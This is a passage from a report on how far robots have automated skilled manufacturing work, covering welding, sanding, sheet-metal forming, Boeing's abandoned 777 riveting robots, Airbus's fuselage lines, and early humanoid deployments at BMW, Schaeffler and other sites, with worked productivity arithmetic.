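The vendor's claims are larger and vary widely. GrayMatter Robotics advertises a two- to fourfold rise in productivity and cites a customer whose sanding time for a motorhome part fell from an hour to six minutes. Surface Finishing (2026) reports the company's claim of "up to" 12 times the output of skilled manual labour. The highest figures presumably come from the parts that suit the robot best, so Life Line's results are a safer guide to what an ordinary customer might expect.

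Earlier attempts to automate sanding in aerospace often failed. *GrayMatter Robotics*, a web page that quotes an article by Ilene Wolff, reports that failed sanding systems outnumbered successful ones at the aircraft supplier GKN Aerospace. GKN initially forecast that GrayMatter's system would finish a part in under four hours and raise production three- or fourfold. The Air Force has hired GrayMatter to develop a robot for sanding aircraft canopies, the transparent covers over cockpits. Defense and Munitions reports that the company planned its first prototype demonstrations for 2026. Workers in all these settings still mask areas that the robot mustn't touch, finish the awkward corners and decide whether the surface is good enough.

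### Forming sheet metal

Factories usually shape sheet metal by pressing it between dies, which toolmakers cut for each part design. Dies are worth their cost for making thousands of car doors, but an air force may need only one replacement panel for an old aircraft. A skilled metalworker can shape that panel by hand, bending the metal slightly past the intended shape because it springs back when the pressure comes off.

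Machina Labs, another Californian company, uses two robot arms to press a sheet into shape a little at a time. According to Mobility Engineering's *How Machina Labs Is Reshaping Defense Manufacturing with AI-Driven 7-Axis Robotics*, the company's RoboCraftsman machine can form, trim, scan and heat-treat metal in a single container. The scan measures how far the finished shape differs from the design. Because the machine needs no dies, it could take work from toolmakers as well as from the people who shape the metal.

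The Air Force has tested the method in stages. In 2022, it paid for a three-month, $50,000 study of robotic forming for low-cost airframes, according to Inknowvation's *Utility of robotic incremental sheet metal forming*. Machina Labs then used the method to make metal moulds for composite parts. The moulds held a vacuum and kept their dimensions once their temperature had stabilised, according to CompositesWorld's *Machina Labs awarded contract for robotic composites manufacturing*. In April 2024, Machina Labs (2024) announced that a depot in Georgia was the first part of the Air Force to use its portable system.

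The early work under a later research contract was to automate the programming of machines that form and cut aircraft skins, according to The Defense Post's *US Air Force Taps Machina Labs for AI-Driven Aircraft Parts Production*. The University of Dayton's research institute is helping to "develop, validate and qualify" the equipment, Dayton Daily News' *UDRI puts cutting-edge AI metals machine to work for Air Force* reports. Robotic forming of aircraft parts, then, is in a pilot stage, and engineers still have to establish that each kind of part is safe to fly.

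### Wiring

Wires bend when touched, so a robot can't assume a wire is still where it was a moment ago. A worker routes the wire without sharp bends, matches each end to the right terminal, and tugs the connector to feel whether it has locked. The robot that learned to insert an Ethernet plug faster than its human operators had learned only one step of this work, which takes a few seconds.

Nexithon Technologies' *Foundry Robotics' $100M Bet* (2026) reports that Foundry Robotics, a Californian start-up, has robotic factory cells that fasten, place, cable and inspect hardware, and that staff can switch them between products such as drones and satellite parts. Foundry bought Avea Robotics so that people can take over when the AI models fail.

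The economics depend heavily on how often a robot cell needs human help. If each intervention takes two minutes and a cell needs one every hour, one person could in principle look after up to 30 cells. If a cell needs help every five minutes, that person could look after two at most.

### Measuring and inspecting

Coordinate-measuring machines have automated much of the measurement of individual parts, and cameras are now taking over some visual checks during assembly. Pailton Engineering is installing three AI-equipped cameras to check that components are present and correctly positioned before an assembly moves to the next operation. Its own production team has been programming them. Detecting a missing component is relatively easy because the factory can photograph as many good and bad examples as needed. Detecting hairline cracks is harder, partly because real examples may be scarce.

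Even a good camera leaves many decisions to people. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 assemblies are faulty, and a camera catches 95 percent of the faulty ones but also rejects 2 percent of the good ones. It would reject 95 faulty assemblies and 198 good ones, and miss 5 faulty ones. Someone would then have to re-examine 293 assemblies, about two-thirds of them good. That is far less work than checking all 10,000, but most of the cases would be doubtful ones.

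### Which robots take over skilled tasks?

Welding is a fairly good example of specialised robots with learned vision taking over skilled tasks, and none of the welding, sanding or forming machines above is a humanoid. But the broader generalisation, that specialised robots are taking over the skilled tasks while humanoids will carry and load, has several exceptions.

Programming has been automated further than most of these tasks, without a robot, and MillBill got most of its accuracy from conventional geometry. Sanding depends on force control and physical models as well as vision. Foundry's cells are a different kind of exception because they switch between products and do several tasks. If these cells prove reliable, specialised machines may lose their lead in assembly and wiring. Rove moves around like a general-purpose robot but only welds.

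The claim about loading is doubtful too. Fixed arms already load machines, so a humanoid would have to compete with them as well as with people. It would probably compete best in a shop with many machines that each need loading only occasionally, because a fixed arm at each one would sit idle for most of the day.

Across these cases, automation has gone furthest where sensors or software can measure what the worker used to judge, and where someone can check the result cheaply. The stages in the table describe the most advanced use of each kind of system, which may be far ahead of the typical factory.

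| Task | Stage reached by late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming CNC machines | Production, as a draft for review | Correct the draft; choose fixtures and tools |
| Setting up | Laboratory, for planning only | Clamp and align the metal; prove the first part |
| Loading and tending | Production | Deal with faults, chips and worn cutters |
| Welding | Production on repetitive joints; pilots of AI welding in shipyards | Fit the pieces; weld difficult joints; make repairs |
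| Sanding and polishing | Production on vehicles; prototypes for aircraft canopies | Mask, touch up and approve the surface |
| Forming sheet metal | Pilot for aircraft parts | Program, qualify and check each kind of part |
| Wiring | Early use at Foundry Robotics | Take over when the robot fails |
| Measuring and inspecting | Production for dimensions and missing parts | Program the checks; decide doubtful cases |

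## Building aircraft and spacecraft

Assemblers drill and rivet an aircraft's skin panels to one another and to the frames underneath. Car makers handed most of their body welding to robots decades ago, but aircraft makers have had more trouble automating drilling and riveting. In 2019 Boeing returned part of that work from robots to its mechanics.

### Why airframes resisted automation

Aircraft factories work at a much slower rate than car factories. A busy car plant finishes a car about once a minute, while Airbus (2026) is working towards 75 A320-family aircraft a month across ten final assembly lines, or about one every four days on each line. Gates reports in *Boeing’s struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl* that Boeing was building 8.3 of its larger 777 jets a month in 2016 and planned to slow to 5.5.

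Low output matters most for jobs that occur once per aircraft. Airbus (2026) reports that CabinMarker, a robot that does the manual part of one step in fitting cabin seats, finishes in 30 minutes what takes an operator 150. If each aircraft needs the step once, a line that completes 7.5 aircraft a month saves 15 hours a month, or about two working days. Airbus also expects less rework and less strain on workers' backs and knees. It planned to deliver the first two robots to an assembly line in Toulouse in late 2026, and operators will still drive them.

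Low output is a weaker explanation for fastening. In 2015, Boeing's chief executive said workers applied 50,000 to 70,000 fasteners by hand to each 777 fuselage, Lincoln Daily News reported. At the 2016 production rate, even the lower figure comes to about 415,000 fasteners a month, which is more than enough repetition for a robot.

Aircraft are hard to assemble with robots because the parts are large and flexible. A fuselage panel can sag under its own weight, and a ten-metre aluminium panel grows by more than a millimetre when it warms by five degrees Celsius. Mechanics cope by nudging the panel, clamping it, or slipping a thin spacer called a shim into a gap. Boeing's managers learned how much they had relied on these adjustments when they brought in robots. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing’s automated 777 production system is back on track*, panels and rivets had not always been in exactly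 the same place, but they were close enough for the mechanics. A robot following a fixed program would drill some of those holes in the wrong place.

Many fasteners also need a tool on each side of the skin. A machine can travel along the smooth outside of a fuselage, but frames and floor beams get in the way inside. Some interior spaces, such as the one under the flight deck, are cramped even for a person.

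Mistakes are hard to undo. The factory can sometimes enlarge a badly drilled hole and fit a bigger fastener, but an engineer has to approve the repair. Serious damage to a large panel can mean scrapping it.

### What a manufacturer has to prove

Aviation rules allow either people or robots to do riveting and sealing, but the manufacturer must show that its way of making the structure is sound. Under American design rules for large airliners, a process that needs close control, such as gluing or heat treatment, must follow an approved specification, and a test programme must support any new fabrication method. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also reviews each manufacturer's quality system, the written procedures for controlling its processes and inspecting the results. The manufacturer must tell the FAA about any change that might affect inspection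 or airworthiness.

Some of these procedures depend on a worker's qualifications. Inspectors who look for hidden flaws with ultrasound or X-rays need certification in the method they use, and aerospace welders take tests on sample joints. A manufacturer can't qualify a robot just by giving it the same exam, because the exam is designed for people, who are expected to notice when something unusual happens.

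To test a drilling robot, engineers would typically begin with test pieces in the same metals and thicknesses as the aircraft. They measure the holes, look for burrs and cracks, and pull fastened samples apart to compare their strength with that of hand-made joints. They repeat the tests with worn cutters and at the highest and lowest permitted speeds, to cover the worst conditions the factory will allow. Then they build a complete section and check it against the drawings. If the robot's readings will replace an inspector's, the engineers must also show that its sensors are accurate enough. The factory needs a record of which program and cutter made each hole, and a safe way for mechanics to finish a joint if the robot stops halfway.

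Boeing introduced its 777 robots together with determinant assembly, a method in which panels are lined up by matching holes in the parts themselves instead of by a rigid frame around them. In tests that began in 2013, Boeing assembled an aft fuselage this way more than a dozen times, according to its *777 Quality Information*. It then put an aft fuselage through 120,000 cycles of simulated flight, three times the design life, and found no problems that came from the new method. The tests showed that the structure would last, but they couldn't show whether the robots would keep up with production, which they later had trouble doing.

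Inspectors can't fully check some work once it's finished. They can measure a hole, but they can't confirm the full strength of a glued joint without breaking it. The factory therefore has to control temperature, pressure, timing and surface preparation while the joint is being made. A robot may have an advantage because it can record the pressure and speed of every pass.

General-purpose robots pose a newer problem, because approval of a process assumes that the process stays the same. When a developer retrains a robot foundation model, the robot may move differently even on tasks it already performed well. Manufacturers can freeze the network once it passes its tests and treat any retraining as a change to the process. The robot can still adjust to a crooked panel, but the factory can't teach it new work as quickly. Manufacturers will probably use these robots first for jobs whose results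 are easy to check, such as fetching parts or placing temporary fasteners.

### How far each task has gone

Automation has advanced furthest in drilling. Machines can hold a drill square to the surface and press with the same force every time, and the factory can measure the resulting hole. Riveting is harder because tools must press on both sides of the skin to flatten the far end of the rivet, a plain metal pin. Large fixed machines do this well when they can reach both faces of a panel. In 2015, Boeing switched on four banks of two-storey riveting machines at its 737 factory in Renton, Washington. The company says they can work twice as fast as people, with two-thirds fewer defects.

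Assemblers apply sealant between parts and over fasteners to keep fuel and cabin air in and water out. A robot can lay an even bead along an open joint, and Airbus's robots in Hamburg seal as part of their riveting cycle. But sealant thickens as it cures, so a long stoppage can spoil the next bead. People still seal most of the awkward corners behind frames and brackets.

In composite lay-up, machines make large, gently curved parts by laying strips of resin-coated carbon fibre over a mould, layer by layer. Boeing makes the wings of the 777X this way. Composite technicians still lay up many smaller parts with tight curves, and they check the machine-laid layers for gaps, twists and wrinkles. *At Boeing's 777X wing factory, robots get big jobs* (Gates, 2016) reports that when an automated platform carried the first 110-foot wing skin to the autoclave, the pressurised oven that hardens it,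 four people walked alongside to prevent a collision. Boeing planned to do without them once the system had proved reliable.

Painting suits robots better than sanding does, because a spray gun doesn't touch the aircraft. The robot mainly has to keep the right distance and speed, so the coat is thick enough to protect the metal without adding needless weight. Workers mask windows and sensors beforehand and touch up defects afterwards. *Walker S2 Airbus trial* (Faust, 2026) reports that Airbus names painting as one of its five main areas for robotics, alongside assembly, quality control, logistics and composites.

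Machines commonly scan large composite parts with ultrasound, while certified inspectors judge the doubtful signals. Robots used to need a separate program for each position on an aircraft where they had to place a scanner or any other tool. Airbus is developing software called Innodura that recognises the aircraft's geometry and replans the robot's path to fit it. Welding robots use the same kind of learned or computed vision to deal with misplaced parts, and it could be useful for several tasks besides inspection.

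Low production volumes don't prevent automation when the alternative is a worse joint. Rocket makers build far fewer vehicles than Airbus, but they make many aluminium fuel tanks by friction stir welding, an automated process. A spinning tool presses into the seam, softens the metal and stirs the two sides together without melting them. The forces are too large for a person to hold the tool, so a machine has always done it. Technicians prepare the edges, clamp the tank and inspect the weld.

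Work inside closed sections remains the least automated. Mechanics climb in to fit brackets, cables, insulation and the fasteners that no machine can reach. Mechanics in the 777 robot building found this manual work slow and difficult.

### Boeing's robots on the 777

Boeing wanted to automate assembly of the 777 fuselage partly to reduce injuries. Fastening panels by hand accounted for more than half of all employee injuries on the programme, according to Buxbaum's *Robots*. The company also wanted to build the existing 777 and the new 777X on one line, which its old fixed tooling made difficult. It called the new system Fuselage Automated Upright Build (FAUB). Kuka, which had long experience in car factories, supplied the robots, and the two companies tested them for months before installing them in Everett, Washington, in 2015.

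Mechanics first levered 14 large panels into place on a wheeled cradle, lined up the matching holes and held the panels together with temporary fasteners. The cradle then rolled to a cell with four robots. One pair worked on the upper half of the fuselage and the other on the lower half, each with one robot outside the skin and one inside. The outside robot drilled each hole and inserted a rivet, and the inside robot flattened the rivet's far end. Mechanics then installed the remaining fasteners and brackets by hand at two more stations.

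Boeing intended the robots to do a smaller share of the work than its publicity suggested. The company says the system automated the drilling and installation of about 50,000 fasteners. But Gates, who visited the building in 2016 for the Seattle Times, reported that the goal was for robots to do the hardest 20 percent of the fastening in each section, on the joints with the thickest metal and largest rivets. Several months later, Jason Clark, the Boeing vice president in charge, told HeraldNet that the "vast majority" of the work in the building was still manual.

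Problems appeared at almost every step. At first the panels didn't fit together well, and Boeing had to go back to its suppliers. Getting panels into position could put production two days behind. When Boeing first tried the robots on a sharply curved part of the skin, their work wasn't precise enough, and workers had to remove several hundred rivets. On another aircraft, someone ran the robots without first simulating a small software change, and the robots damaged a skin panel so badly that Boeing had to replace it.

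The engineers responded by running the robots slowly and adding one type of rivet at a time. This made sense for quality, but it left work unfinished. Boeing moves its aircraft down the line on schedule regardless, so other mechanics had to finish the jobs later, sometimes after the aircraft had left the building. Some mechanics worked long overtime with two days off a month. One veteran employee told Gates, on condition of anonymity, that each section arrived with hundreds of incomplete jobs.

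Boeing's executives blamed much of the disruption, with some justification, on late parts, including those held up by a strike at a supplier. By September 2016, the new building had completed only 20 fuselage sections and was making one section for every second aircraft. That output is hard to reconcile with Boeing's later statement that it had fully implemented the system by the end of 2015.

The system seemed to recover for a while, and by early 2017 drilling was starting on time. Designers had replaced rivets that the robots struggled with by using Hi-Loks, threaded pins that a worker or machine secures with a collar. Boeing's data showed about one-tenth as many accident repairs in the new building as on the traditional line, although the new building was also producing less. The company expected to be making every fuselage section there within months.

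In mid-2019, Boeing began replacing the robots on the forward and aft fuselage sections of the 777 with flex tracks, a simpler machine it already used on the 787. Boeing had struggled to keep the robots inside and outside the fuselage moving in step, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019). Reuters' *Boeing drops automation system used to build 777 jets* (2019) cites industry sources who described problems with reliability and rework. With flex tracks, mechanics attach flexible rails to the outside of the fuselage, a numerically controlled drill travels along the rails making the holes, and mechanics put in the fasteners.

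| Heavy joints in the 777 fuselage | Drilling | Fastening |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and aft sections before the robots | Mechanics with hand tools | Mechanics |
| Forward and aft sections with the robots | Outside robot | Robots on both sides of the skin |
| Forward and aft sections with flex tracks | Drill on rails that mechanics attach | Mechanics |
| Middle section | Outside robot | Outside robot inserts the pins; mechanics add collars inside |

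Boeing kept the robots on the middle section and disputes that it gave up on automation. The table suggests that it gave up the robot working on the inside. A rivet has to be worked from both sides at once, whereas a pin and collar let the machine finish outside before a person finishes inside. The forward and aft sections also taper and curve more than the middle, which may help explain the change, but the published accounts don't separate the two causes.

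Boeing says flex tracks require less work by hand than the robots did. Mechanics now install fasteners that the robots were supposed to install, but the total handwork could still be lower if the robots left enough rivets to remove and redo. Flex tracks also still do the drilling, which is among the most physically demanding parts of the job. Boeing said it planned no change in total staffing on the 777, and it had earlier expected the 777X to need more workers than the 777.

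Today's robots, with learned vision, might have dealt with the misplaced panels that delayed Boeing by up to two days in the early months. But Boeing had largely solved that problem by 2017, two years before it dropped the robots. The remaining difficulty was pressing a rivet accurately from both sides of a curved skin, thousands of times, at the pace of the line. Stiffer machines, better force control, or a fastener that doesn't need two robots would help more with that than better cameras.

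### Airbus in Hamburg

In October 2019, a month before Boeing confirmed its retreat, Airbus opened a fuselage assembly line with 20 robots in Hamburg. The line joins curved panels, or shells, into sections and then joins the sections into fuselages for the A320 family. It is used particularly for the longer sections of the A321LR.

Airbus' *Features new standards in digital automation* (2019) describes two stages of fuselage assembly. In the first, eight light robots on a system called Flextrack drill 1,100 to 2,400 holes in each joint that runs along the length of a section. They also countersink the holes, widening the top of each so the fastener's head sits flush with the skin. In the second, 12 larger robots with seven axes of movement join the centre and aft sections to the tail. For each joint that runs around the fuselage, they drill and countersink the holes, apply sealant and insert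 3,000 rivets. Lasers measure the position of the parts beforehand, and self-driving vehicles deliver materials.

In the first stage, a light machine travels along the skin and makes the holes, much like the method Boeing adopted when it dropped its robots. The second stage is more ambitious because the robots also seal and insert rivets. At this scale, even very good robots would leave some rivets to repair. If each rivet independently had a 99.99 percent chance of being installed correctly, about a quarter of the joints would contain at least one faulty rivet.

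When Airbus announced the line, it discussed quality and efficiency but gave no figures for defects, output per worker or staffing. It also didn't explain how much of the work inside the fuselage people still did. Hamburg therefore doesn't prove that Airbus succeeded where Boeing failed. Airbus did continue to automate. Airbus (2023) lists lightweight robots for joining sections among the features of a new final assembly line in Toulouse. Airbus would probably have been more cautious if it had regretted its first attempt, but that is weak evidence compared with a count of rivets that needed rework.

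Both companies use machines for exterior work that is repetitive and easy to reach, and both have invested in measuring or redesigning the parts so that the machines can do it. Neither has replaced a mechanic with a robot that does the whole job.

### Humanoids inside the fuselage

The argument for humanoid robots is stronger inside an aircraft than in most factories. Frames, steps and unfinished floors block wheels, and nobody can redesign a fuselage to suit a wheeled robot the way a shop can move a bench or widen an aisle. A rail that reached every corner would itself get in the way. A robot with legs could in principle step over a frame, hold on with one hand and work with the other.

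Airbus tested this idea in COMANOID, a European research project that began in 2015. It used two humanoids, the Japanese-built HRP-4 and TORO from the German Aerospace Center. The robots had to plan where to place their feet and hands, keep their balance while pushing on something, and track their position with cameras. The project demonstrated bracket assembly inside a full-size mock-up of the front of an A350 fuselage at Airbus's site in Saint-Nazaire. The task was realistic because an airliner contains thousands of brackets, which hold cables, pipes and insulation.

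A demonstration in a mock-up leaves out much of what would make the job hard in production. In a real fuselage, the robot would work beside people and near finished parts that it could damage if it fell. It would also have to install brackets fast enough to justify the space it takes up, since only a few workers fit inside a section at once. Boeing's riveting robots failed because of a different problem, so solving these wouldn't necessarily help with riveting.

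The second trial began when Airbus bought the Walker S2 humanoid from UBTech, a Chinese robot maker. UBTech announced the purchase in January 2026 and said the two companies would look for more uses in aircraft manufacturing. Airbus said the cooperation was in the early concept-testing stage, according to Reuters' *China's UBTech to Supply Humanoid Robots for Airbus Manufacturing* (2026). Fliegerfaust's *Airbus humanoid robots* (2026) interpreted that wording as showing curiosity rather than commitment.

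Faust found that, by April 2026, Airbus had not disclosed where the trial was taking place, how many robots it involved or what they were doing. Nor had Airbus published how long the robots took, how often people had to step in, or what safety arrangements it used. Without these details, nobody outside the two companies can count the purchase as evidence that humanoids can assemble aircraft. The missing details aren't evidence of failure either, because companies often keep early trials quiet for commercial reasons.

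UBTech's own reports suggest that its robots are still some way from doing assembly work. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says the company sold 921 full-size humanoids in that period. Its list of the industrial uses it had been validating doesn't include assembly, only carrying materials, loading and unloading sheet-metal parts, sorting, and stacking goods on pallets. In laboratory tests of loading and unloading, its robots succeeded 75 percent of the time. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that the company said in January that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker.

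An aircraft maker could still use a humanoid robot to fetch tools and parts, which takes up part of mechanics' time. This would save skilled hours without the robot touching the aircraft or changing its approved processes. But wheeled carts already do some of this work on open floors. Legs would justify their cost mainly in places carts can't go, where a fall would also do the most damage.

Chinese aircraft makers have also announced plans for humanoid robots. The state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) has been developing a humanoid called Fengxing-001 since 2024, partly for aircraft manufacturing. Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) reports that it is about 1.8 metres tall, weighs 80 kilograms and can handle loads of up to 15 kilograms. AVIC's most specific claim is that two or three of the robots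 could do the work of four to six people when loading missiles onto aircraft, according to its staff. In September 2026, the chairman of COMAC, which makes China's airliners, said the company would build a training ground for AI and bring humanoids into its production workshops, according to a Jiemian News report carried by the news portal Sina. As of April, Boeing had not announced a comparable humanoid programme.

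## What general-purpose robots do in working factories, and how well

Car factories have gone further with humanoid robots than aircraft factories have. Humanoids have loaded metal parts for BMW and carried bins for the parts maker Schaeffler, and Hyundai plans to use thousands of them. But most humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to stages, shops, schools and laboratories.

### How many are at work

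Nobody publishes a count of the general-purpose robots working in factories. Market research firms count the humanoids that manufacturers build or ship, then sort them by intended use. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*).

Other counts differ further. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 shipments for the same six months, a figure that ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) attributes to Smart Analytics Global. ChinaTechNews also reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese manufacturers alone. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports Interact Analysis's estimate of 2025 production.

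| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | Share in working use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped | 13% manufacturing, 5% warehousing and logistics |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 shipped | About 30%, in real-world work of every kind |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 shipped | Over 70% "industrial and commercial" |
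| Chinese industry alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 shipped, Chinese manufacturers only | Not given |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | Over 20,000 built | About 10%, in real-world applications |

The 70 percent figure may seem incompatible with the others because "commercial" could include robots that companies hire out for shows, which earn money but do no factory work. Counterpoint Research reports that one model from AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, is popular in China's rental market for performances.

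DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports the newest count, also from Counterpoint, of more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If manufacturing kept its 13 percent share, factories received about 5,000 of the 38,000. The real number is probably lower, because shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the recent growth. Robots from 2025 would add at most about 3,000, because roughly that many went into real-world work of any kind that year, according to IDC's figures.

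About 8,000 is therefore a generous estimate of the humanoids that factories had received by the end of September. Some will have been practising, collecting data or waiting for repairs, so the number doing production work was probably in the low thousands. By comparison, factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). The 8,000 figure leaves out another kind of general-purpose robot, ordinary robot arms that run foundation models.

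### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The most detailed record of a humanoid in a factory comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure tested its Figure 02 robot in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed three on a fixture in each cycle for a conventional robot arm to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over 11 months the company's robots, working ten-hour weekday shifts, loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running.

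The claim about 30,000 cars is easy to misread. The robot probably contributed one load of three parts to each car, since three parts for each of 30,000 cars comes to 90,000.

The deployment was also smaller than Figure's early publicity suggested. In February 2025, its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had only practised outside production hours until sometime in March, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited chore during production. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that there were two robots by the end of the pilot. A single robot would need 125 shifts, or about half of the 11 months, to work 1,250 hours.

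Figure published three targets but not the results: a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; correct placement of all three parts in more than 99 percent of cycles; and no human interventions during a shift. The totals of 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours work out to about 72 parts an hour, or one three-part load every 150 seconds. An 84-second cycle would give about 129 parts an hour. The robot may have worked too slowly, but the average doesn't prove that it missed its cycle time, because its running time may have included testing or waiting for the line.

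A robot that met the 99 percent accuracy target would still get about four loads wrong in a ten-hour shift, which contains about 430 loads at 84 seconds per cycle. To need no interventions, it would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself.

The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02. It had to move in three directions and hold electronics and wiring in a small space without overheating. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, and retired Figure 02.

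Figure 03 has since started a different job at Spartanburg, called sequencing. The robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says this work is common in car factories and could expand. Sequencing is harder than loading a fixture because the parts lie at different angles and overlap. The robot also has to pull a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the work as a first demonstration and does not report output.

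### Carrying parts and bins

BMW chose a different robot for its plant in Leipzig, Germany. AEON, from Hexagon Robotics, has arms and a roughly human upper body but moves on wheels. BMW first tested it at the plant in December 2025 and planned another test from April, before a full pilot in the summer (BMW Group, 2026). The pilot had begun by June, in battery assembly and component production, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026).

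One of AEON's jobs for BMW is to pick up a spoiler and carry it about a hundred feet from one production line to another. Hexagon Robotics' president, Arnaud Robert, described the job in an interview for *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026). It suits a mobile robot better than a fixed arm, which could pick up the spoiler but couldn't deliver it. Hexagon looks mainly at cycle time and human intervention when it judges whether a pilot is ready for production, but the public accounts of the Leipzig pilot don't give results for either.

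The American company Agility Robotics has more operating experience. Its humanoid Digit mainly moves totes, the plastic bins that factories and warehouses use for small items. Sellers reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, and about 25,000 at Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98 percent "operational accuracy". Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites.

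Those hours suggest a small fleet. A robot that works one ordinary shift runs for about 2,000 hours a year, so 65,000 hours is about 33 robot-years. Agility says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years, which would make the average fleet 11 or 12 robots, or fewer if they worked longer days. The company's 2025 revenue would have covered about 18 robots for a year at the rent it plans to charge for its next model. Some of the nine sites may not have working robots yet, because an Agility statement carried by I-Connect007 refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities.

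Agility's orders are much larger than its current fleet. It has a three-year contract for 1,000 robots, but GeekWire reports that one undisclosed customer placed all the orders and that their value depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

UBTech has more robots in the field, and most of its customers make cars or electronics. Earlier versions of its Walker robot have worked at BYD, Geely and Foxconn plants, among others. But MERICS describes UBTech's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests. Counterpoint Research reports that UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half, so it would need to ship about 4,000 in the second to meet that target.

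Other Chinese companies have put robots on production lines. AgiBot has installed groups of its G2 robots at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car components. Galbot announced successful tests on lines at the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint Research lists these as signs of industrial progress but gives no cycle times, fault rates or staffing figures for them.

### Plans for larger fleets

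Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. Sellers reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla would take a year or more to reach 20,000 robots a week, and that sales to other companies should begin around the end of 2027. At that rate, Tesla would build more humanoids in a week than the whole world shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Besides how many robots Tesla can build, a factory owner would need to know how quickly and reliably Optimus works.

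Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at Hyundai and Kia plants over the next few years. They are due to start sequencing parts in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030.

Hyundai's Atlas robots are training at a centre beside the company's car plant in Georgia, which began pilot operations in June 2026 and opened fully in September. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that Atlas is learning to prepare materials and sort parts into assembly order. Hyundai plans to expand the centre to about ten times its present size. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes the robots lifting wheels and carrying parts around car bodies and shelves, while researchers stand beside them and watch their movements on monitors. Atlas must pass tests at the centre before it moves to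 a production line.

The two-year gap between sequencing and assembly is sensible because a robot that forces a connector or cross-threads a bolt during assembly may leave damage that nobody notices until later. A robot that puts a part in the wrong trolley slot when sequencing can delay the line, but someone can usually move the part.

Analysts disagree about how soon such plans will succeed. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 robots a year by 2030, and by October IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Interact Analysis thinks large-scale commercial adoption is unlikely within five years and that a turning point may come after 2032. Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in production use in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028.

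The cautious forecasts fit the deployments so far, but they may underestimate what robots can learn, because robot software has improved quickly since January. Better software will do less to keep robots' forearms from wearing out or to shorten the time a manufacturer needs to prove that a robot is safe.

### How to read a productivity claim

A useful measure of a robot's output is the number of good parts it produces in each scheduled hour:

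good parts per hour = (3,600 ÷ c) × n × u × s

Here c is the cycle time in seconds, n the number of parts in each cycle, u the share of scheduled time in which the robot is running, and s the share of parts it handles correctly. For example, a robot that loads three parts every 84 seconds, runs for 90 percent of its scheduled time and places 99 percent of parts correctly would load about 115 parts an hour correctly. A company can make a poor robot look good by publishing only the best of these numbers.

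Hours of operation mainly measure experience and durability. Agility's 65,000 hours are good evidence that Digit can keep running at customers' sites, but a slow robot accumulates hours as quickly as a fast one. The total number of parts or totes handled is more informative if the company also gives the hours and the number of robots.

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on the task. If Schaeffler's 98 percent means the share of totes that Digit moved correctly, it failed on about 500 of the 25,000. If Digit moved one tote a minute and a person spent three minutes on each failure, the failures would take less than four minutes of that person's time per hour. A factory could easily tolerate that. But if a robot installed 98 percent of aircraft fasteners correctly, more than 98 percent of panels with 200 fasteners would have at least one fault.

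Claims that compare robots with workers also need to include the people who look after the robots. Let r be the robot's output as a share of a worker's, and h the hours that people spend supervising, resetting and repairing it for each hour it runs. The labour it saves per hour is then

r − h

UBTech said in January that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a worker. If efficiency means output per hour, that puts r at 0.5 or below. The company hopes to reach 0.8 by 2027. The table shows how much difference supervision makes at each level.

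| Human time per hour of robot running | Labour saved if r = 0.5 | Labour saved if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 30 minutes | None | 18 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 15 minutes lost | 3 minutes |

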